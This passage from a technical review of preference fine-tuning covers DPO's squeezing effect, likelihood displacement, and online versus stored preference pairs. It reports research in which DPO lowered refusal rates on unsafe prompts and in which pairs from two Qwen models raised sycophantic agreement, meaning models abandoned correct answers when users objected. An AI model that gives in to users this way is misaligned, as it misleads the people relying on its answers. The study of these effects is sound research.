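Pushing down a rejected response raises all the other logits, and the most likely of the other responses gains the most. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that policy-gradient methods make the same update, scaled by the advantage, when a sampled token has a negative advantage.

The table shows the update with η = 1 for a policy with four responses. Entropy, in nats, is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread.

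| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Lower the fourth once | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.79 |
| Lower the fourth five times | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Lower the first once | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The fourth response has a probability of only 0.01, yet one update that lowers it raises the probability of the first response by 0.08. Most of that increase comes from the second and third responses, although the update did not depend on their quality. After five such updates, the policy nearly always gives the first response. If an update lowers the probability of the first response instead, all the others become more likely.

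When a small step pushes down response l, another response gains probability only if its own probability is above Σ_k p_k² − p_l. The sum Σ_k p_k² is 0.458 here, so pushing down the fourth response gives a threshold of 0.448, and only the first response is above it. If the first response is pushed down instead, the threshold is below zero and every other response gains. *BAPO* (2025) derives a similar rule for reinforcement learning, where lowering the probability of a likely token raises entropy and lowering that of an unlikely token reduces it.

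### Fresh and stored rejections

Suppose that the responses to be lowered come from a distribution q. Averaged over q, the change in each logit is

η(p_j − q_j)

If q is the current policy, this is zero, so a baseline does not change PPO's average update. With fresh sampling, a response with a probability of 0.01 appears in about one sample in a hundred, so updates like the one in the second row of the table are rare.

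With stored data, q stays fixed while the policy moves away from it. A rejected response returns in every pass through the data, however unlikely it has become. DPO's weight w shrinks only slowly as the margin grows. With β at 0.1, a margin of 20 means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of nearly 500 million, yet w is still 0.12. It falls below 0.01 only at a margin of about 46. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also says that, in models that process images and text, the weight often fails to suppress updates from rejected responses that the model already separates easily from the chosen ones.

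Training on fresh samples can still narrow the policy in one respect. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when training lowers the probability of a wrong token, the most likely alternative gains far more probability than valid but less likely ones. In the last row of the table, the ratio of the second response's probability to the third's rises from 3.3 to 4.1, even though the distribution as a whole is more even.

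The calculation so far leaves out the chosen response. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, and each logit can move independently, the chosen and rejected terms in DPO's update cancel for every other token's logit. With the third response chosen and the fourth rejected, one step of size 1 gives the four responses probabilities of 0.52, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.003. The most likely response loses probability, so probability no longer concentrates on it.

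This cancellation does not hold for longer responses. After the first token where the chosen and rejected responses differ, their later tokens follow different text, so the two halves of the update act in different contexts. Shared parameters can also spread the effect of each half to other contexts. We therefore need experiments to tell whether DPO concentrates a real policy.

### The squeezing effect in language models

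Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called this concentration the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a softmax classifier, lowering the probability of one option always raises the probability of the most likely of the others. They also argued that the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the lowered option is unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland illustrated the difference with a 50-class classifier that started with most of its probability on classes 5 to 11. When they lowered the probability of class 11, the most likely class, that probability moved to classes 6, 9 and 10. When they instead lowered class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 gained probability and every other class lost it, including 6, 9 and 10.

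They then trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO, using 5,000 stored pairs from each of two data sets. During training they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random text. Nearly all of these became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position in each chosen response and added these up. Over eight epochs (passes through the data) the total rose from −113 to −63. Supervised training had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90.

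This is direct evidence that next-token predictions became sharper. A forward-KL fit to the target should keep good alternatives likely, but rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability faster than the chosen response did. A reverse-KL fit would not explain the result either, because it would favour responses that are both likely and highly rewarded, whereas squeezing favours the most likely token whatever its reward.

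More supervised training before DPO sped up the later decline, as the theory predicts, because it leaves the policy more peaked and the rejected responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland did not track online DPO, since its responses change from round to round. They inferred from the classifier that fresh samples reduce squeezing in language models.

An analysis of single updates may also describe a whole training run badly. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the final model's responses and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether the positive and negative halves of the gradient pushed the model towards them. In DPO on Pythia-2.8B, the positive half accounted for most of the push on prompts like those in training, and the negative half had no clear effect. On a different set of prompts, the negative half at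 first pushed the model away from the final responses and later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, the negative half mostly offset the positive half, which is consistent with keeping alternatives available. If squeezing alone determined where DPO ends up, the negative half should also have pushed the model towards the final responses on prompts like those in training.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied what happens to the chosen response, whereas squeezing concerns the most likely tokens. They call it likelihood displacement when the chosen responses become less likely on average even though the loss falls. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

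Some decline in the probability of chosen responses is expected. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that if the chosen responses are distributed like samples from the reference model, their average change in log-probability is −KL(π_ref‖π). This cannot be positive, so any change to the policy lowers the average. The target distribution can also require a decline, because it lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below β·log Z, and a chosen response may only be the better of two poor ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) attributes displacement at the optimum partly to the form of the penalty, and proves a necessary condition for avoiding it that the standard KL penalty does not meet.

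Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment removed most of the complications of normal training. A model read one statement and replied with one token to say whether it agreed. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
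|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

This result comes from how the network computes its logits. If the logits were independent, the preferred token would always gain. But the network represents the prompt as a vector and takes its inner product with a fixed-length vector for each token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have related vectors. When training moves the prompt's vector, a token gains according to how well its own vector matches the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

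Suppose, as a simplification, that each token's vector is a single number for agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is preferred to "Never", training moves the prompt's vector towards agreement, because "No" minus "Never" is +1. One step of size 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. The logit margin of "No" over "Never" grows as intended, but if "No" started with probability 0.90 and the others with 0.05 each, "No" falls to 0.70 and "Yes" rises to 0.29.

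The same idea extends to whole responses. For one pair and a small step, the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋

where g₊ and g₋ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The chosen response loses probability when the gradients point in similar directions and g₋ is longer. Unlikely rejected responses tend to have longer gradients. In the four-response example, the logit update has length 1.20 when it lowers the fourth response and 0.51 when it lowers the first. Similarity and low probability can therefore both contribute to displacement.

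Razin and colleagues turned their analysis into a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). It has nearly the same form as the expression above with the sign reversed:

CHES = H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the network's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The team trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. On the UltraFeedback data, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement, while in groups with low scores the chosen responses became more likely. Two other measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

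Displacement can make a model less safe even when it is trained to refuse. The team sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another and moved probability to harmful answers.

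The models generated these pairs themselves, so sampling responses from the starting policy does not prevent displacement. Human-labeled pairs from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. This goes against any simple rule that a model's own responses are safe and other models' responses are harmful. The comparison does not test online DPO, because the team did not resample the pairs during training.

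### Four combinations of chosen and rejected responses

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) varied the sources of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They describe three properties of DPO: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the data.

Yan and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker than their experiments. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the slope for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(y₊)/π(y₋), which becomes very large as the probability of y₋ approaches zero. But training does not adjust probabilities directly, and the slopes with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, and both shrink as the margin grows. They also argue that reward models avoid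 the problem because their gradients are balanced, but DPO's gradients are just as balanced with respect to its implicit rewards.

In a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, the chosen responses gained probability at first and later declined, while responses outside the data gained, as predicted. The team then simulated different data sources by starting responses meant to be the policy's own at a probability of 0.12 and all others at 0.02. When both responses in a pair started at 0.12, the best responses reached about 0.6, with little dispersion.

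The language-model experiment used mathematics problems and the Baichuan2 models. For on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight answers per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The off-policy chosen answers were the data set's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B. The figures are the percentages of answers that received full marks from GPT-4:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
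|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Data set | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Data set | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The smaller model's results fit the squeezing account well. Replacing Qwen's rejected responses with the model's own raised its score by 8.8 points when the chosen responses were also its own, and by 6.0 points when they were the data set's solutions. Changing the source of the chosen responses mattered less. In the larger model, however, pairs with no on-policy responses came second, ahead of both mixed combinations. Mixed pairs have a different weakness, because the model can widen the margin by learning to tell two writing styles apart without learning which mathematics is correct. The team also reports that rejected responses lost probability most slowly when both responses in the pair came from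 the policy, which is consistent with the idea that slower suppression helps.

Yan and colleagues' dispersion and Ren and Sutherland's squeezing are different accounts of where the lost probability goes, and a later measurement favours squeezing. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 dialogue pairs. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.9, that of the rejected ones by 26.4 and that of unrelated responses by 27.6, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.9. Responses outside the training data therefore lost probability too, unless they were already likely. These runs lasted five or six epochs, and Yan and colleagues note that developers typically train DPO for one, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

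### What the repairs reveal

The simplest fix is to add a supervised loss that raises the probability of the chosen response. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this prevented the fall in refusal rates. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more. Most high-scoring pairs contained either two refusals or two harmful answers, and training on either group alone also lowered refusal rates. Pairs of similar responses are therefore a cause of displacement in this setting, while the supervised loss only counteracts the effect of displacement on the chosen response.

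*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that performance declined on tasks outside the training target even with a supervised term in the loss. The implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2. Keeping the chosen responses probable therefore does not protect everything else, though we can't tell how much the supervised term helped because there was no run without it.

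Other repairs limit the push on rejected responses. Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by

g = σ(50·(s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. At s = 0.20 the factor is 0.99 and training is almost unchanged. At s = 0.05 it is 0.08. They compared this with several alternatives on Pythia-410M, measuring changes in log-probability from the supervised model:

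| Method | Treatment of rejected responses | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Push fades slowly | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended supervised training, then DPO | Made likelier before DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | Weaker push on all of them | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | Push stops at a target margin | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Log-ratios pulled to fixed targets | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
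| Gate-DPO | Weaker push on unlikely ones only | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Gate-DPO's result supports the claim that pushing down unlikely responses causes the collapse. But IPO and Cal-DPO prevented most of it without checking how likely the rejected response was. All three methods stop or nearly stop pushing at some point. Gate-DPO also keeps the loss from levelling off, which maintains the upward push on the chosen response, so its success has more than one possible explanation.

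Ren and Sutherland proposed extending supervised training to both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO begins. The rejected responses then have a high probability when DPO starts, much as fresh samples would. In their tests on Qwen1.5-1.8B, this slowed the squeezing, and after four epochs of DPO the model's responses beat those from the usual procedure 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs, the extended training reduced the harm to unrelated responses but did not stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely. A higher starting probability only delays the problem if training keeps reusing the same rejected responses, whereas online DPO replaces them.

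Weakening the push too much also hurts performance, since negative gradients are part of what makes DPO better than supervised training. When Yan and colleagues gave the rejected response a separate β and reduced it from 0.1, results on poem generation stopped improving consistently below about 0.08. Correcting DPO's unwanted effects on probabilities also does not necessarily produce better responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after a correction for multiple tests.

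## The same loss with different samples: the Google DeepMind study and its successors

If stale rejected responses distort a policy, fresh samples should give better results even when the loss stays the same. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained policies with the same loss, either on stored pairs or on pairs that the policy generated during training. Fresh pairs gave better policies on all four data sets, and the team then tested five explanations for the gap. Later studies found that some models do better when trained on stored pairs from other models than on their own pairs.

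### IPO and the simulated judge

The loss is that of IPO, the squared-loss relative of DPO. If m is the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, relative to the reference model, then

L = E[(m − 1/(2β))²]

Unlike DPO, IPO narrows any margin that has grown past a target. The paper's main text gives this target as β/2, but the general form in its appendix gives 1/(2β), and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model only with 1/(2β). At the study's default β of 0.1, the target margin is 5.

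No policy can give every pair a margin of exactly 5. If three equally common responses have a clear ranking, margins of 5 between neighbours add up to a margin of 10 between the best and the worst. The least-squares fit gives 3.3 between neighbours and 6.7 between the best and the worst. These margins equal the differences in win rate against a random draw from the three (one third and two thirds), divided by β.

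To avoid paying human raters to evaluate every checkpoint, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons and treated its predictions as ground truth. A preference model takes two responses together and predicts which one is preferred. They used this model to relabel the original pairs, and both the offline and online runs started from these labels. In offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In online runs, a proxy preference model of the same size trained on those pairs and then labelled new pairs that the policy generated at every step.

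The four data sets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Before preference training, the team trained the policy to imitate both responses in every pair, so that its output resembled the stored pairs. They then plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from this supervised model. To measure the win rate, the judge compared the checkpoint's responses with those of a policy trained online with the judge's own verdicts.

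Win rates rose with the KL divergence and then fell, as training began to exploit errors in the proxy model or gaps in the stored data. At equal KL, online training generally had a higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on every data set. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning cannot easily explain the online advantage, because the offline curves pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

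### The shuffled-data test

An online policy keeps changing, so it is trained on a wider range of responses than the stored data contain. To test whether this coverage explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, and the two runs' statistics agreed to about 0.1% for most of the training. To test coverage, they shuffled the pairs, so the new policy was trained on the same responses with the same verdicts, but in a different order.

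Policies trained on the shuffled data did little better than policies trained on the original stored pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where they nearly matched the online result. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance fell once the order was thoroughly mixed. Tajwar and colleagues had also found that slightly old samples can be good enough.

The shuffled data included all of the proxy model's preference labels, but they did not help much out of their original order. This also rules out the explanation that those labels are simply a better training signal than the stored pairs, which was plausible because a separate preference model can generalise to new responses.

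### Better responses and better classifiers

The stored responses might also be too poor to learn from. To test this, the team used the final online policy to generate both responses in every pair, relabelled the pairs with the judge and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy improved only slightly on the supervised model, although the policy that generated its data had a very high win rate.

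Tang and colleagues point out that IPO's theory fails here. If the online run had converged and both stages had used the same judge, the offline optimum would be the online policy itself. They suspect that the theory's assumption of full coverage is at fault. A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose that the supervised model gives an ordinary answer 98% of the time and two good answers, A and B, 1% each. If each answer has its own adjustable score, training with β at 0.1 has the following effect:

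| Pairs in the data | Ordinary answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| A preferred to B | 89% | 11% | 0.1% |
| A preferred to the ordinary answer | 38% | 57% | 5% |

The loss is zero in both trained cases, but comparing two good answers does not directly train the policy to stop giving the ordinary answer.

Two more data sets support this reading. In the first, each pair had one response from the supervised model and one from the online policy at step 800. In the second, the responses came from the online policy at steps 800 and 4,000.

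| Sources of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original pairs, close to the supervised model | Among the best |
| Supervised model and step 800 | About as good; the order varied by data set |
| Steps 800 and 4,000 | Worse, despite the large contrast |
| Step 4,000 twice | Barely better than the supervised model |

Offline training worked best when at least one response in a pair resembled what the policy wrote at the start. But missing comparisons cannot explain why training on the shuffled data failed, because the shuffled pairs included responses from every stage of the run.

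The next possible explanation is that offline policies write worse responses because they classify pairs less accurately than a preference model does. The proxy preference models did classify more accurately, reaching 70–90% on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But online policies stayed below about 50% accuracy on the stored pairs and still wrote better responses than offline policies with 60–70% accuracy. Among the offline runs, accuracy correlated little with win rate. No policy, online or offline, could rank its own samples significantly better than chance.

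A policy can classify pairs well and still write poorly because the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. All the policies made the stored chosen responses less likely, and the offline policies did so most. They still classified pairs correctly because they made the rejected responses even less likely. An online policy can do this only to a limited extent, because responses that become rare also disappear from its training data.

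### Removing the push on rejected responses

To check whether contrastive losses cause the gap, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with best-of-2, which trains only on the winner of each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of the three data sets tested. On the third, Chatbot Arena, the two were about equal, with offline training slightly ahead at high KL.

With best-of-2, unlike before, training on shuffled online data did about as well as online training at the same KL. Coverage therefore seems to account for most of the gap when the loss only trains the model to imitate winners, but not when it also makes losers less likely.

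This suggests that stale data hurt most when the loss lowers the probability of responses. The squeezing effect could explain this, because many rejected responses in shuffled data come from a much earlier or later stage of the run and are unlikely under the current policy. Training the model to imitate outdated preferred responses does not cause this effect.

The evidence for this inference is indirect. Besides pushing down losing responses, IPO differs from best-of-2 in having a reference model and a target margin. Best-of-2 was compared only over the range of KL that it reached, and problems with stale data might appear at higher KL. Stale data can also do harm without a negative gradient, as it did in the best-of-N runs in Tajwar and colleagues' bandit experiment.

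### Larger policies and the limits of the comparison

The last explanation was that the gap would vanish in larger models. The team trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters and compared each method's best results, measured as the 90th percentile across runs. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank slowly but remained at 11 billion. The gap between online training and shuffled data shrank much faster on two of the three data sets. Results on Chatbot Arena were unclear.

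The KL explanation predicts a shrinking gap for more flexible policies, but the gap could also shrink because larger models generalise better from badly timed examples. The larger policies trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, and the proxy model stayed at 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues expect that a larger proxy would raise the online peak and widen the gap again.

The study did not test PPO, which is designed for on-policy samples, because the team did not see a clear way to train it offline. The results cover IPO and best-of-2 on small models, with prompts from the training set and a simulated judge. Other contrastive losses may behave similarly, since the team had earlier found similar trade-offs between KL and win rate for DPO and IPO.

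Even with the same loss formula, the direction of the fit and the target both depend on where IPO's pairs come from. The experiment shows that the source and timing of samples matter a great deal, but it cannot show whether they matter in themselves or because they change what the loss fits.

### When a policy's own pairs do worse

In Tang and colleagues' study, the stored responses were no better than what the supervised model could write. Many developers instead use stored pairs from stronger models. They also use "on-policy" more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), for example, applies it to pairs from a recent checkpoint as well as from the current policy. A developer can generate pairs from a recent checkpoint in one batch before training, which takes less compute than sampling at every step.

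Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?*, compared the two kinds of pairs in two rounds of DPO. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models wrote. For its own pairs, the policy wrote two responses to each of the same prompts at the start of a round. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

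| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
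| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

In the first round, Llama-3, which had already gone through preference training, gained three times as much from its own pairs as from stored ones. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own pairs as from stored ones, but after a round on stored pairs, its own pairs worked much better. For Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, stored pairs were better from every starting point, although many of the differences were under two points.

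Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In "preference injection", the policy knows little about what the judge likes and needs diverse pairs. In "preference fine-tuning", it can already find good responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs. To separate these properties from the question of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. By their measures these were better but less diverse than the UltraFeedback pairs. The gains, in points, were:

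| Pairs | Gain from the supervised model | Gain after a round on stored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Written by Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Written by Zephyr | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, training on Llama-3's preference pairs had nearly the same effect as training on Zephyr's own, so being on-policy made little difference. In the second round, Zephyr's own pairs led by four points with the length correction, but the two were tied at about 37% without it.

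The diversity measure is less convincing. It is the average difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, recorded while the model trains on them. DPO trains the model to widen that difference, so a high value may mean only that the model can easily distinguish the two responses in each pair.

The team also offers a rule for choosing the training data. PairRM compares the policy's responses with the stored ones on 2,000 prompts, and the developer trains on whichever kind wins more often. The policy's own responses won 62% of comparisons for the initial Llama-3, 40% for the initial Zephyr and 23% for the initial Phi-2. The rule picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, which covered five models with three starting points each, and failed only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs.

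When the team replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, which uses a hinge loss on the margin, the pattern was similar on Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2. However, Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on stored pairs and then on its own pairs, although the rule had favoured its own pairs in this case.

These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found that fresh samples help most when good responses are rare under the policy. The difference probably comes from the offline data. In most of Tajwar and colleagues' tests, the offline responses came from the reference model, so few were good, whereas UltraFeedback contains good answers that a weak policy cannot yet write. Sun and colleagues' policies also sampled only once per round, so they had little chance to reach better responses in small steps, as a fully online policy can.

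### Differences between tasks and the value of mixing

The better source of preference pairs can also depend on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) used DPO to train two Llama-based models with 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback pairs or pairs from the starting model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's own pairs gave win rates that were 5.7 points higher than UltraFeedback pairs on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on recommendations. Each task covers only a subset of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, so the smaller differences may be noise.

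Overall the two sources were nearly tied, and an equal mixture beat both without using more pairs:

| Pairs | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Own | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 29.4 |

The mixture also performed best when Li and Khashabi replaced UltraFeedback with another data set, HelpSteer2. They did not draw new samples from the model during training, so the near-tie is weak evidence about fully online methods. But the mixture's lead suggests that outside responses contain something useful that the model's own samples lack.

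### Pairs from two weak models

Stored pairs can help even when the policy could have written better responses itself. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* attributes this to the difference in quality between the two responses in each pair. A controlled test used the number of bold section headings in a response as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per response. Supervised training on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1. DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 1.1.

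The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a supervised version of Llama 3.1. A small model wrote all the chosen responses, a smaller one wrote all the rejected ones, and nobody checked which was better. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
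| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | Several models, many of them much stronger | 63.0 |

The best of these data sets matched the original, for which GPT-4o had ranked responses from much stronger models. In tests with 21 pairs of Qwen models, gains grew with the difference in quality until that difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Tülu got worse when the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were paired with those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In these runs, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability. The paper suggests that DPO may suppress good behaviour when even the rejected responses are much better than the policy's own.

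*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the same approach in a full training recipe. The pairs from Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, mentioned earlier, covered 200,000 prompts. Further supervised training on Qwen 3 32B's responses made the Olmo reasoning model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on the LiveCodeBench programming test from 75.8 to 81.9. Its score on IFEval, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

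The developers then applied on-policy reinforcement learning, which raised these three scores to 72.5, 83.5 and 89.0. They report that reinforcement learning produced larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised training. Zephyr's best result also came from training on other models' pairs first and its own samples second. In Olmo 3, the reinforcement learning stage also added new information, such as whether an answer was correct or a program passed its tests, so the later gains can't be attributed to fresh samples alone.

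Training on pairs from two different models can also have effects that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32% for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter instruction model. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models raised it to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

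The pairs contained no explicit examples of giving in, but Qwen 3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. IPO and five other contrastive losses raised that rate at least as much as DPO did, while supervised training on the chosen responses raised it less than half as much as DPO. Training on Tülu 3's original pairs, which came from a varied pool of models that included the policy itself, slightly lowered the rate. When Blank and colleagues replaced those pairs with pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

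A contrastive loss trains the model on any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses, even one unrelated to quality. If the same policy writes both responses, their source cannot create such a difference, but a judge that favours agreement still could.

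## DPO compared with PPO and GRPO

PPO usually beats offline DPO when both learn from the same preference data. Its lead averaged 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks in one comparison and was much larger in competitive programming. Such comparisons change the loss, the samples and the use of a reward model at once. When DPO also got fresh samples, most of the gap disappeared on instruction-following and some mathematics tasks, but it remained large in the programming experiments.

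### Safety training and iterative DPO

Xu and colleagues, whose three-response example showed that DPO can favour answers missing from the data, looked for the same weakness in a real data set. SafeRLHF contains over 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The team preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction data set, so its own answers did not resemble the stored pairs. Scoring models that played no part in training gave these results:

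| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Alpaca | −2.62 | 41.6 |
| Then DPO | −4.19 | 55.4 |
| Then PPO | 1.69 | 99.5 |
| Supervised on SafeRLHF's safe responses, then DPO | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| Supervised on SafeRLHF's safe responses, then PPO | 4.47 | 99.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9 |

Supervised training on the safe responses brought the model closer to the stored pairs, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16.4 points. The closer match may not explain the whole gain, because this training also teaches safe answers directly. PPO was almost perfectly safe without the extra training.

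In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses at the start of each round, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. After four rounds, the safety rate matched PPO's, but helpfulness did not recover and stayed 7.4 points below that of PPO started from a supervised model trained on the same safe responses. The helpfulness gap may remain because DPO uses only which response scored higher, while PPO also uses by how much.

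Each round also used the previous round's policy as its reference model. If every round reached its optimum with the same rewards, the policy after four rounds would be proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(4r(y)/β), where π_ref is the first round's reference. A β of 0.1 would then be equivalent to a β of 0.025 in a single round, so some of the gain could come from a weaker KL penalty.

The choice of preference pairs affected both methods. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised DPO's safety rate to 95.8%, with helpfulness at −2.86. PPO on the same filtered data scored 94.9% and −8.04, so DPO beat it on both measures. The remaining pairs taught PPO's reward model only about safety, and it gave higher scores to refusals. The study's main SafeRLHF table compares DPO on the filtered pairs with PPO on the full data, so it does not show this reversal.

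### The three ingredients of strong PPO

How well PPO does also depends on its implementation. Xu and colleagues added three components in turn and tested them on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The model was the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, and the score is the percentage of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved:

| Version | Problems solved (%) |
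|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6 |
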